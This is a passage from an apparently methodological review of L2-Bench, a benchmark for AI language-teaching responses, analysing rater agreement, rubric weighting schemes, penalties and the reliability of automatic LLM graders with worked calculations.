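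The publisher's staff showed no sign of favouring their employer's benchmark. They rated the tasks' authenticity at 4.28 on average, lower than the 4.52 from outside practitioners. The lowest national figure the team mentions is Japan's, at 3.71, which Edgell and colleagues think fits chance variation better than a cultural bias. The 30 Japanese ratings came from at most six people, too few to tell whether the low figure reflects one or two severe raters or a real difference in how English teachers work in Japan.

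### When disagreement carries information

Edgell and colleagues argue that disagreement among practitioners is informative and not just noise. They cite Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), who object in *Modernizing Ground Truth* to how educational AI researchers use agreement statistics. Many researchers require a certain level of agreement, such as a kappa of 0.8, before they use data. Some report that raters discussed their differences until they reached the required level, but don't explain how the raters resolved them.

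Requiring consensus can remove disagreements that were worth keeping. One experienced teacher may call a hint good support, while another thinks it gives away the answer, and both may have defensible reasons. High agreement also doesn't make the labels valid. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) calls for researchers to put validity and educational impact ahead of consensus.

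Thomas and colleagues say that low agreement may come from random noise, a vague definition or real differences between raters, and they want researchers to find out which. They recommend reporting who the raters were and how they resolved disputes. Raters could also give more than one label to an ambiguous case and say how confident they are.

If a team skips that investigation, it can treat high agreement as proof that practitioners share a concept and low agreement as proof that the concept is complex, so no result could count against the benchmark. The claim that disagreement is informative needs a test that could show it to be false.

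Asking practitioners to rate the same tasks again a month later would test whether their disagreements reflect lasting differences of view. If their new ratings differed from their old ones as much as from their colleagues' ratings, the disagreement would be mostly noise.

Another test would be whether the disagreement follows known differences between the raters. Edgell and colleagues attribute it to different pedagogical frameworks, so teachers with different backgrounds should rate differently. But when they compared practitioners by recruitment source, experience and region, they found only very small differences. They count this in the benchmark's favour, since it suggests that the criteria suit a wide range of practitioners. It also counts against their explanation of the disagreement, but only weakly, because teachers from the same country can have very different ideas about grammar,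 and the team doesn't report asking the raters about their beliefs.

Real disputes should also cluster around particular questions. They did in Autenrieth's study, where experts agreed about building knowledge, split over emotions, and mostly kept their positions in the next round. A developer could respond to such a split by rewriting the criterion or limiting it to certain situations. L2-Bench's adequacy ratings are harder to use because each one covers a task's whole set of criteria. A rating of 3 doesn't show which criterion the practitioner disliked, although some raters may have explained this in the optional comments.

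Thomas and colleagues also propose checking labels against outcomes, such as students' later errors. Suppose researchers used practitioners' ratings of lesson plans to predict how much students learn from them. If keeping each group's ratings separate predicted learning no better than averaging them all, the disagreement between groups would add no useful information about learning. It might still reflect sincere differences in values, which test scores may not capture.

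### What a high adequacy rating leaves open

Practitioners who approve of a set of criteria might still have written different ones or given them different points. For example, two teachers could both reasonably give L2-Bench's rubric for the lesson on AI and music a 4, even if one wanted to replace the criterion on a recognised sequence of activities with one on pronunciation and the other thought that criterion was the most important.

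The practitioners also gave this rating in the first stage of the study, before they compared any responses. The rating was therefore partly a prediction that the criteria would separate good responses from poor ones.

A rating of the whole set can easily hide an objection to one part of it. One of L2-Bench's seven criteria for managing students' emotions gives 7 points for showing understanding and empathy. Practitioners rated this set of criteria above the target, yet Autenrieth's experts disagreed about whether AI should attend to learners' emotional well-being at all. Language teachers may be more comfortable with the idea, but one who objected to the empathy criterion and liked the other six would probably still have given the set a good rating.

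Asking about each criterion separately would not take much more work. L2-Bench has 72 consensus criteria, so a panel of 20 would need to make 1,440 judgements to calculate Lawshe's ratio for each one. That is almost exactly the number of adequacy ratings the team collected, and each judgement would be quicker because it concerns one sentence instead of a whole rubric. The panel could also write their own criteria for a few tasks before seeing the list, to show how much of it they would have come up with themselves. Only about half the panel would support a criterion with a ratio near zero, and the team could rewrite it, restrict it to certain tasks or stop calling it a consensus criterion.

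## How weights are set and how much they matter

Experts who agree on a list of criteria still have to decide how many points each one is worth. Benchmark teams do this in several ways, and few can explain why a criterion is worth 6 points instead of 8. Psychologists who study prediction have argued since the 1970s that the choice of weights usually matters less than people expect.

### Asking experts for points

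The simplest way to set weights is to have experts choose a number on a scale. L2-Bench's guide describes only weights of 10, 5 and 2, but its consensus criteria use every whole number from 2 to 10, and about four in five of their weights lie between 4 and 8.

Assigning points directly is quick, but it doesn't force experts to prioritize some criteria over others. In TutorBench, for instance, most criteria have the top weight. Experts also use numbers differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 9.

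Dividing 100 points forces an expert to choose, because giving more points to one quality leaves fewer for the others. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI rebuilds scientific figures as editable slides, gives structure 30 points, editability 25, text accuracy 20, layout 15 and visual detail 10.

Dividing the total weight directly among the criteria is manageable for five qualities but not for a hundred. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, therefore divides the total among categories first and then among the criteria in each category. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight goes to the others in its category. When all of them apply, the weights range from 0.08% for using the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

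The weights depend on how the team drew up the list of criteria. People tend to give a quality more points in total when it appears as several criteria instead of one, which decision researchers call splitting bias.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

In the 1970s, the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process, in which an expert compares two criteria at a time and says how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose a teacher compares three criteria for the lesson on AI and music. She thinks a complete plan is twice as important as use of the text and four times as important as realistic timings. She also thinks use of the text is three times as important as realistic timings.

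| | Complete plan | Uses the text | Realistic timings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 56% |
| Uses the text | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 32% |
| Realistic timings | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 12% |

With three criteria, the weights are easy to calculate by hand. Multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives 2, 1.14 and 0.44, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 56%, 32% and 12%. This is a shortcut to the principal eigenvector, which Saaty used for a table of any size. L2-Bench's points for the same criteria (10, 8 and 6) are 42%, 33% and 25% of their total, so this teacher gives timings much less weight than the benchmark's team does.

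Her answers don't quite fit together. If a complete plan matters twice as much as the text, and the text three times as much as the timings, a complete plan should matter six times as much as the timings, but she said four. Saaty's consistency check measures the size of such contradictions:

consistency index = (λ − k) ÷ (k − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index ÷ average index for random answers

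Here k is the number of criteria. Multiplying the first row by the weights and adding the results gives 1 × 0.558 + 2 × 0.320 + 4 × 0.122 = 1.686. Dividing this by the first weight gives λ = 3.02, and the other rows give the same value. With perfectly consistent answers, λ would equal 3. The index is therefore about 0.009. Random answers about three criteria give an average index of 0.58, so the ratio is about 0.02, well under the usual limit of 0.10.

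Suppose she had instead said that timings were twice as important as a complete plan, and kept her other two answers. Her answers would then be circular, as the consistency ratio of 0.63 shows. The weights would be 33%, 38% and 29%, so someone who saw only the weights would think she found all three criteria about equally important.

The check can't catch an expert who is consistently wrong. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as criteria are added. The ten criteria in the music lesson need 45 comparisons, and all 72 of L2-Bench's consensus criteria would need 2,556. Comparing only criteria within the same sub-competency would take 116, which a panel could finish in one sitting, but those comparisons wouldn't determine how to weigh one sub-competency against another when a task requires both.

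### Fitted and equal weights

Instead of assigning weights themselves, experts can judge whole responses and let a statistician find the weights that best reproduce their verdicts. In a simple version from *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the correlations between experts' decisions to accept a report and six measures of its quality ranged from 0.31 to 0.55. Weights proportional to these correlations range from 11% to 21%, fairly close to the 17% each measure would get under equal weighting.

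Fitted weights carry over the experts' biases, such as a liking for polished prose. If the weights follow simple correlations, two overlapping criteria each get full credit for the same quality. A serious fault that never occurs in the sample gets no weight. L2-Bench would also have too little data to fit weights for its task criteria, since each appears in only one task.

Equal weights require no judgement about importance, but they still make a quality count for more when more criteria measure it. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a response that gets the capital of France wrong scores higher than one that correctly names Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing.

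However a team sets its weights, it can check them against the opinion of an expert panel. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims about importance and proposes testing them with the rank correlation between their size and Lawshe's content validity ratio, which reflects how many experts call each criterion essential. A value near 1 means the weights rank the criteria close to the panel's order, and a negative value means less essential criteria tend to earn more points. The test covers only the order, so weights of 10 and 9 would give the same result as 10 and 1.

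### Weights that depend on the class

L2-Bench varies the weights of its universal criteria because the same fault can matter more in one reply than in another. For example, language that is too difficult is a serious fault in a reply to a beginner but a trivial one in a reply to the beginner's teacher.

| Universal criterion | Weight in each situation |
|---|---|
| Suits the learners' age | +10 for pre-primary and primary, +5 for secondary, +2 for older learners |
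| Language at the right level | +9 if addressed to a learner, +2 if addressed to a teacher or other professional |
| Suits other learner characteristics | +10 for special educational needs, otherwise +5 |
| Suits the learning purpose | +10 for exams, special purposes or teaching a subject in English, +5 for general English |
| Suits the learning context | +10 if the request describes it fully, otherwise +5 |
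| Unsuitable for cultural sensitivities | −10 if addressed to a learner, −5 if addressed to a professional |
| Unsuitable for the teacher | −10 if inexperienced, −5 if experienced |
| Unsuitable for the available resources | −10 if resources are scarce, otherwise −5 |
| Breaches data privacy guidelines | −10 if the task involves personal data |

Under these rules, a response with language at the wrong level loses 9 of 40 points (22.5%) in the task about speaking anxiety, but only 2 of 68 (3%) in the music lesson. The low weight is sensible for advice that only the teacher will read. But a lesson plan often contains questions or worksheets for students, and the rule gives the language in those the same +2.

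The rules also complicate comparisons between age groups. Suppose a response earns 80% of the other 60 positive points and also suits the learners' age, which is worth 10 points for primary school learners and 2 for adults. It scores (48 + 10) ÷ 70, or 82.9%, for primary learners and (48 + 2) ÷ 62, or 80.6%, for adults. The weights alone cause this gap of about 2 percentage points. For seven of the nine models, Edgell and colleagues report average scores for primary and adult learners that differ by 1.3 points or less, so the weights could hide or create differences of that size. In *MBABench-2.0*, by contrast, each category keeps its share of the total regardless of which criteria apply.

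The consensus criteria in L2-Bench have fixed weights. After their pilot, Edgell and colleagues planned to vary the weights by context too, because the student raters found that some criteria depended on context more than others. That would have helped with criteria such as the one that rewards early support even when a class doesn't need it.

### The case that weights hardly matter

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), the statistician Howard Wainer argued that equal weights usually predict an outcome almost as well as the best possible weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected evidence for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One of his examples used graduate students' test scores, earlier grades and undergraduate college to predict how professors would later rate them. The correlation with the professors' ratings was 0.48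 for an equally weighted sum, 0.38 for weights fitted to some of the students and tested on the others, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings.

Fitted weights can do worse than equal weights because they pick up chance patterns in the sample. But in another of Dawes's examples, telling neurosis from psychosis with a personality test, fitted weights did better, reaching 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

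A second reason is that two sums of the same items tend to agree whatever the weights are. If criteria are unrelated and responses pass each one equally often, the correlation between weighted and unweighted scores is:

correlation = sum of weights ÷ √(number of criteria × sum of squared weights)

For the ten weights in the music lesson, the correlation between weighted and unweighted scores is 68 ÷ √(10 × 518), or 0.94, if the criteria are unrelated. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.3, because good plans tend to be good in several ways, it rises to 0.99. Much more uneven weights lower the correlation. With one criterion worth 10 points and nine worth 1 point each, it would be 0.58 for unrelated criteria and 0.85 for criteria correlated at 0.3.

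For the argument to hold, the items should be positively correlated with one another, and a higher value on each must point towards a better outcome. Dawes also put his items on a common scale first, so that each varied by the same amount.

Penalties don't break the rule about direction as long as their signs are right, since losing points for a fault is equivalent to earning them for avoiding it. Giving a weight the wrong sign does much more harm than giving it the wrong size. For example, one L2-Bench conversation criterion deducts 7 points when a chatbot doesn't lecture the learner. A weight of zero, or almost any positive weight, would do less harm.

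Penalties are more likely to break the condition on correlation. A detailed lesson plan meets more of the positive criteria than a vague one, but it is also more likely to include something unsuitable. Suppose one model's detailed plans earn 75% of 60 positive points but assume equipment that the school lacks in 40% of tasks. Another model's plain plans earn 70% and never make that mistake. With a 5-point penalty, the first model leads 71.7% to 70%. With a 10-point penalty, it drops to 68.3% and loses. L2-Bench uses both penalties, depending on how well equipped the school is.

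### Stated weight and effective weight

The points next to a criterion are its stated weight. How much the criterion actually affects differences between scores, its effective weight, also depends on how often responses meet it. If nearly every response meets a criterion, it adds the same points to nearly every score. For a criterion that is independent of the others, the contribution to the variance of the scores is:

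variance contributed = w² × p × (1 − p)

On its own, a criterion contributes w²p(1 − p) to the variance in scores, where w is its weight and p is the share of responses that meet it. A 10-point criterion that 98% of responses meet contributes 100 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 1.96. A 5-point criterion that half of responses meet contributes 25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25. The 5-point criterion therefore has more than three times as much influence on how scores differ.

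Overlap between criteria also changes their effective weights. Two 5-point criteria that always receive the same verdict act as one 10-point criterion. At a pass rate of 50%, they contribute 25 to the score variance, compared with 12.5 if they were independent.

The difference between models' pass rates on a criterion matters most when ranking them. If one model meets a 10-point criterion in 98% of responses and another in 97%, the first gains an average of 0.1 points per response over the second. If they meet a 5-point criterion in 40% and 60% of responses, the second gains an average of 1 point per response over the first.

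Edgell and colleagues report that models almost always pass the consensus criteria on surface qualities, such as formatting and staying on topic. Those criteria can have very little effect on the ranking, whatever their weights. A teacher can still reasonably give 10 points to an essential requirement that every current model meets, because the points reflect how bad it would be to miss it. But pass rates are a better place to start than points when explaining why one model beat another.

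### Two tests from October 2026

Yang and colleagues tested whether better weights help a rubric identify the response people prefer. Their method uses GPT-4.1 to judge which of two criteria matters more for a given request. The model makes each comparison twice, in opposite orders, and a preference counts only if both results agree. The more important criterion then gets a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Saaty's procedure turns these comparisons into weights, and if the consistency ratio is too high, the model repeats all the comparisons. The new set replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

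The comparison used six sets of requests. Each request had two responses, one of them labeled as preferred. All methods used the same criteria and verdicts from the automatic grader, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, counting a tie as half a success, for equal weights and three of the eight other methods tested.

| Test set | Equal weights | Model assigns points directly | Less weight for correlated criteria | Paired comparisons |
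|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

The largest improvement over equal weights was 4.2 percentage points, from 72.0% to 76.2% accuracy, a relative gain of 5.79%. The average gain across the six sets was 2.6 points. Reducing the weight of correlated criteria, which involves no opinion about importance, gained 1.7 points, so a good part of the benefit may come from not counting the same quality twice. Letting the model assign points directly gained only 0.2 points.

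Some of the gain may also come from breaking ties. Two responses that meet the same number of criteria tie under equal weights, and a tie counts as half a success. Any set of weights that orders such pairs correctly more than half the time will therefore score higher. Yang and colleagues also chose two of the method's settings separately for each test set, which could slightly inflate its scores, although the results were stable across most values.

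Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, use a method called conformal weighting, which weights each criterion by how sure the grader is of its verdict. They ask the grader about each criterion in six different wordings and take the majority verdict. They then compare the split in the vote with about 2,000 earlier judgements whose correct verdicts are known. The weight is roughly the share of those judgements that were at least as far from the correct verdict as the new vote is from its majority verdict. A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. If the vote splits four to two, and 15% of the earlier judgements were at least that far off, the weight is about 0.15. Finally, they rescale the weights to add up to 1.

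This method beat equal weights in every combination of three graders and five test sets, with relative gains of 1.84% to 21.50%. It also beat the four other ways of using uncertainty that the team tried. The largest gain was from 62.5% to 75.9% accuracy. In that case, taking the majority of six verdicts with equal weights raised accuracy to 68.2%, so repeated voting explains 5.7 of the 13.4 percentage points.

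Weighting by certainty suits a developer who wants to limit the damage from an unreliable grader, but it is riskier as a measure of teaching. A grader can be sure that a plan includes timings and unsure whether the activities will engage teenagers, even though engagement may matter more to the class. The weights can also differ between two responses to the same request, because the grader may be more certain about one than the other.

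Neither study tested teachers' weights. Yang and colleagues removed any weights that came with the criteria and left comparisons by experts to future work. Pan and colleagues did not measure importance. The results show that weights can affect close comparisons between two responses, but not that L2-Bench's points are better than equal points. The method closest to L2-Bench's was direct scoring by a language model, which barely improved on equal weights, though experienced teachers might do better.

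### When a high score hides a serious fault

Suppose a response earns all 60 of a rubric's positive points but also commits a fault with a weight of −10. Its score is 50 ÷ 60, or 83.3%. If the fault is an activity that reveals a child's medical history to the class, teachers would consider that score too high.

Such a fault is even harder to see in a score averaged across tasks. A model that commits it in one task out of 100 loses only 0.17 percentage points overall, while the top two models in L2-Bench are 1.4 points apart. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that negative criteria have little effect on the headline score and that a model can do well while occasionally violating one. Their earlier paper also described a child-safety criterion, worth −10 for offensive content and −5 for sensitive content that needs a teacher's guidance, but the published list of nine universal criteria doesn't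 include it as a separate entry.

A response can lose just as few points for missing an essential requirement. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* includes a measure of this called failure score retention, the highest score a response can keep after failing one criterion that most of a panel calls essential and meeting all the others. In the music lesson, a response that lacks a complete 45-minute plan could still score 58 out of 68, or 85%. If the panel also thought the language level was essential, retention would be 97%, because that criterion is worth only 2 points.

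One remedy is to make penalties larger. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) does this for AI agents that answer questions about medical research. Its rubrics have 10 to 12 positive points, and an answer loses 6 points for citing a fabricated source or one the agent never retrieved, so an otherwise perfect answer drops to between 40% and 50%. Of 639 answers by agents that had read the relevant review of the evidence, 15 scored below 60%. All 15 would have passed without the penalties for bad citations.

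Large penalties also magnify disagreements between graders. A second penalty in the same benchmark subtracts 4 points for citing an irrelevant source. In one comparison of 169 answers, the main automatic grader applied it to 1% of them and another grader to 43%. Switching graders changed which agents could be ranked above others, and most of the main ranking results returned when Gumus removed this penalty. A large penalty is safer for citing a source the agent never retrieved, which software can check, than for citing an irrelevant one, because relevance is a matter of opinion.

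Other remedies change how the points are combined. A cap limits the score of any response with a serious fault, and a veto sets that score to zero. A benchmark can also report faults separately from the score, or require a response to meet a minimum number of criteria, as ClinConsensus does. The next table applies these rules to three invented responses, using a rubric with 30 positive criteria worth 2 points each and one fault worth −10.

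| Rule | Meets all 30, has the fault | Meets 24, no fault | Meets 9, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 83% | 80% | 30% |
| Cap of 50% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Veto | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Separate reporting | 100%, one fault | 80%, no faults | 30%, no faults |
| ClinConsensus threshold | 100% | 71% | 0% |

A veto is the clearest response to a fault that should rule a lesson plan out, but it lets one verdict decide the whole grade. Suppose 5 of 1,000 responses have a serious fault, and a grader finds all five but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would veto 25 responses, 20 of them by mistake. A person could check 25 responses in a few hours, so a veto is workable if someone confirms each one. A cap on the score does less harm when the grader is wrong, but someone has to choose and justify the maximum.

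A response reaches the threshold by meeting any ten criteria, so a few scattered successes aren't enough, but a response with faults can still reach it. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. They checked whether responses reach the threshold by collecting easy, generic points. That was possible in about half of the cases, but only about 1% of the responses that reached the threshold did so without any content specific to the case.

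The threshold lowers scores a lot. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9%. Across all the models, 2,608 responses met 8 or 9 criteria and scored zero. The physicians who answered cases for Zheng and colleagues met a median of 9 criteria, so at least half of their answers would also have scored zero.

Separate reporting seems the best of these options for comparing models, because it keeps apart information that the other rules combine. Edgell and colleagues already publish violation rates alongside L2-Bench's scores. With separate figures, a school could set its own limit, for example by rejecting any model that breaches privacy rules, however well it plans lessons.

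### Re-ranking under different weights

A team that can't justify every weight can at least recalculate the scores with different weights to see whether its conclusions change. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, reports such a check. Its four levels of importance are worth 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. The team re-ranked the models with equal weights, with a flatter scale of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and with a steeper one of 1, 9, 25 and 100. The team also tripled the weights one category at a time.

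The rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when two rankings are identical. The lowest value was 0.944, which with nine models corresponds to a single swap between neighbours, so no model moved by more than one place. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, four alternative sets of weights left the order unchanged, but there were only three agents to rank.

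A small change in weights can also reorder one part of a ranking and leave the rest unchanged, so it helps to find the weight at which two models change places. Suppose model A explains a language point clearly in 90% of responses and model B in 80%, while A identifies the cause of an error in 50% and B in 70%. If the first criterion is worth 8 points and the second 5, B leads by 9.9 to 9.7. If the second stays at 5, A overtakes B once the first is worth more than 10. A teacher can use this result without knowing the correct weight, as long as she can decide whether it should be above 10.

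*ReFigBench* applies the same idea to a comparison between a specialised workflow and a direct one. With GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex, the specialised workflow stays ahead until editability makes up nearly half of the rubric, so most disagreements about weights would not change the result. With another model, MiniMax-M3, the two workflows come out about equal, and the lead changes at almost exactly editability's default weight, so a small change in the points would decide which workflow came out ahead.

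L2-Bench's team has not published a check that varies the weights. Edgell and colleagues re-ranked the nine models on the hardest 267 tasks, on 504 tasks practitioners had reviewed, and with an adjustment for length. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 1.00, 1.00 and 0.89, respectively. They conclude that the order does not depend on how the scores are combined, but all three versions kept the original weights.

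The researchers have promised to release all the scored responses, so anyone could run the missing test of how much the weights matter. One version would use equal weights while keeping the penalties negative. Another would multiply each weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each pair of models stays in the same order. A third would double the penalties.

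Most of the weights are close together, so changing them would probably have little effect on the overall ranking. Qwen3 32B, at 65.8%, and Magistral Small, at 50.7%, are too far behind to move up, but Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 are only 0.3 points apart and could easily swap places. Testing different weights is more important for the rankings on individual skills. Managing activities in class has only two consensus criteria, worth 7 and 5 points, so changing either weight could affect which model scores highest on that skill.

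## Whether people and models apply the criteria consistently

Changing the weights can't correct a wrong verdict. If a grader decides that a plan's timings are realistic when they aren't, the plan gets undeserved credit whatever positive weight that criterion has. The score therefore depends on whether people and models recognise when a response meets a criterion.

L2-Bench tested the consistency of both people and models. In the last stage of its main study, 145 practitioners marked responses as passing or failing each rubric criterion. Their raw agreement was 89.8%, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.362, far below the minimum of 0.67 that Krippendorff suggests for tentative conclusions.

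### Agreement on passes and on failures

Both figures can describe the same verdicts, because most responses pass most criteria. Suppose two practitioners each give 100 verdicts.

| | Second practitioner passes | Second practitioner fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First practitioner passes** | 90 | 4 |
| **First practitioner fails** | 4 | 2 |

Raw agreement is 92%. But each practitioner passes 94 of the 100, so chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06). Kappa is therefore about 0.29, from (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887).

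The table shows a real problem, even though kappa tends to be low when nearly everything passes. The first practitioner failed six criteria, and the second agreed on only two. If the same eight disagreements had occurred alongside 46 shared passes and 46 shared failures, kappa would be 0.84, and each practitioner would have confirmed 92% of the other's failures.

Practitioners in L2-Bench agreed only modestly beyond chance, judging by the alpha. The alpha is better evidence of consistency than the 89.8% raw agreement, which Edgell and colleagues take as a sign that practitioners converge on what competent work looks like. Two people who each passed 95% of criteria at random would agree 90.5% of the time. If the 89.8% counts pairs of practitioners, a second practitioner would confirm a colleague's failure a little over 40% of the time. That is a weakness in a benchmark for strong models, which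 differ mainly in the few criteria they fail.

### Reference answers that lose marks

A reference answer should earn full marks, but the practitioners passed only 80.9% of the criteria on these answers. The website labelled every response at this stage as an AI response, so they did not know they were marking the experts' work. The label may have made some practitioners stricter.

Edgell and colleagues conclude that even the best answers are ambiguous when people check them against a rubric, but an answer can also fail a criterion because it lacks something. If every practitioner fails a reference lesson plan on its timings, the plan probably needs new timings. If they disagree, the criterion may be vague, or they may have different ideas of how fast teenagers read. The team would have to rewrite the answer in the first case and the criterion in the second, and an overall pass rate doesn't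 show which is more common.

Part of the shortfall may also come from how the team counted, because a good answer should not meet a negative criterion. The printed rubric for the speaking anxiety task has seven criteria, one of them negative, so a perfect answer meets six of the seven, or 86%. If the 80.9% is the share of all criteria that practitioners marked as met, they may have found much less wrong with the reference answers than the figure alone would indicate.

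The team expected a figure close to 100%, which suggests that they had allowed for this, but they don't explain how. Their test of automatic graders on reference answers certainly included criteria for which the correct verdict was "not met". The share of these criteria, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, ranges from 18% to 31% depending on the grader. It should be the same for every grader, since they all marked the same answers, so these figures are only rough. Separate pass rates for positive and negative criteria would settle the question.

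### Choosing the automatic grader

To choose a grader, the team tested three models on 48 tasks with 875 criteria: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Only some prompts included the reference answer. Some asked for just the verdict, while others gave worked examples and asked the model to explain its reasoning first. Nine of the 15 combinations of model and prompt graded responses that practitioners had also marked, and the other six graded reference answers. The table gives kappa between each of the nine and the practitioners' majority verdict.

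| Prompt | DeepSeek V3.2 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone, with reference answer | 0.746 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| Verdict alone, without reference answer | 0.698 | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning first, with reference answer | 0.594 | 0.561 | 0.518 |

The reference answer raised kappa by about 0.05 for each model. Asking models to reason before grading lowered kappa by about 0.16, which is surprising because models often do better on hard problems when they reason first. The prompts that asked for reasoning also included worked examples, but the reasoning seems the likelier cause of the drop. When Rao and Callison-Burch added five worked examples to a prompt for grading chemistry answers, accuracy rose slightly, from 78.0% to 80.7%.

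Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate at grading reference answers, with 89.9% of its verdicts correct. The prompts for this test left out the reference answer because the grader would otherwise have compared that answer with itself. The 89.9% therefore doesn't measure accuracy with the prompt the team eventually chose.

The team also tested whether models repeat their own verdicts. Four models, including Kimi K2.5, graded 76 criteria from five tasks three times with each of four prompts. When the prompt included the reference answer and didn't ask for reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict all three times on every criterion, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so on 94.7% of them. Kimi K2.5 did so on only 72.4% with a prompt that left out the reference answer. On average, verdicts were stable for 93% of criteria when the prompt asked for a verdict alone and 84% when it asked for reasoning.

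The team chose Sonnet 4.6 for its stability, even though DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with practitioners slightly more often. This was reasonable because the difference in accuracy was 0.9 percentage points, or about three criteria if both figures cover the 326 for which the team had matching practitioner verdicts. But a perfect stability result on 76 criteria is still compatible with a grader that changes its verdict on up to about 4% of criteria. A grader can also be stable without being accurate, for example by passing everything.

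### What the kappa of 0.746 measures

In their main text, Edgell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.746 between their chosen grader, Sonnet 4.6, and the practitioners' majority on 326 criteria. However, their appendix lists 0.746 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.719 for Sonnet 4.6. The accuracy, recall and F1 score in the main text imply a kappa of about 0.84, so at least one of the main text's figures is wrong. The appendix's figures for each of these two models are consistent with each other, so 0.719 is the safer number.

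Neither figure is comparable with the practitioners' 0.362, which measures how well individuals agree with one another. The grader's kappa measures how well the grader agrees with a majority, in which one person's mistakes tend to be outvoted.

Suppose four practitioners each judge about 85% of criteria correctly and make mistakes independently, and half of the correct verdicts are passes. Any two of them agree 74.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.49. The majority of three is right 94% of the time, so the fourth practitioner agrees with it 81% of the time, for a kappa of 0.61. The fourth practitioner is only as accurate as the others, so her higher kappa comes from comparing her with a majority instead of one person.

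L2-Bench's majority also required two-thirds of the practitioners to agree, which removes criteria on which they split evenly and which are probably the hardest to judge. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that the two statistics are not directly comparable, but say the grader matched or beat the practitioners' consistency in seven of nine combinations. A fairer test would leave out one practitioner at a time and compare both that person and the grader with the rest. TutorBench's comparison favoured the experts instead, because each expert's verdict counted towards the majority.

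Figures in the appendix imply that Sonnet 4.6, the chosen grader, passed about 94% of the criteria that the practitioners' majority passed and failed about 78% of those that the majority failed. The team says that catching failures matters most, because a missed failure could put poor material in front of learners, and it set a recall target of 80%. The published recall of 0.938 is well above that target, but it appears to measure how well the grader recognises passes. The grader's recall for failures, at about 78%, is just below the target.

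### One prompt or many

L2-Bench's software sends each criterion to the grader separately. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested whether this kind of complexity pays off. The study, from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the model sees the whole rubric and returns one mark.
- **List of items:** the model judges one item at a time, yes or no, and software adds up the results.
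- **Decomposition:** a model splits a descriptive rubric into smaller criteria, and software fits their weights to artificial examples.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before grading starts.
- **Optimised prompt:** software searches for the wording that produces the smallest errors on artificial examples.

The second method is closest to L2-Bench's, though it doesn't use weights. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's marks were from the experts' marks on average, as a percentage of the scale. A dash means the team did not test that combination.

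| Material | Single rubric | List of items | Decomposition | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | – | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | – | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | – | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| AI agents ordering DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | – | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best on three kinds of material and nearly best on the fourth, but judging items separately helped some weaker models. On the biology answers, where rubrics had up to 22 items, judging them separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Small models may have trouble with long lists, and the newer models that L2-Bench considered as graders should have less.

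L2-Bench still has reason to ask for a verdict on each criterion, because developers couldn't tell from a single mark what to fix. But Dev and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that separate calls make a strong grader more accurate, although they compared only total marks, in which a wrong pass and a wrong fail can cancel out. L2-Bench's team could test this idea by asking Sonnet 4.6 for all the verdicts on a response in one reply. Since each task has about 18 criteria, this would also replace about 18 calls with one.

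### The answer key and the criteria

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much a grader relies on criteria and how much on a model answer. Six configurations of two language models answered open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then graded one another's answers. For 12 questions, Lin repeated the grading with parts of the rubric removed. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders.

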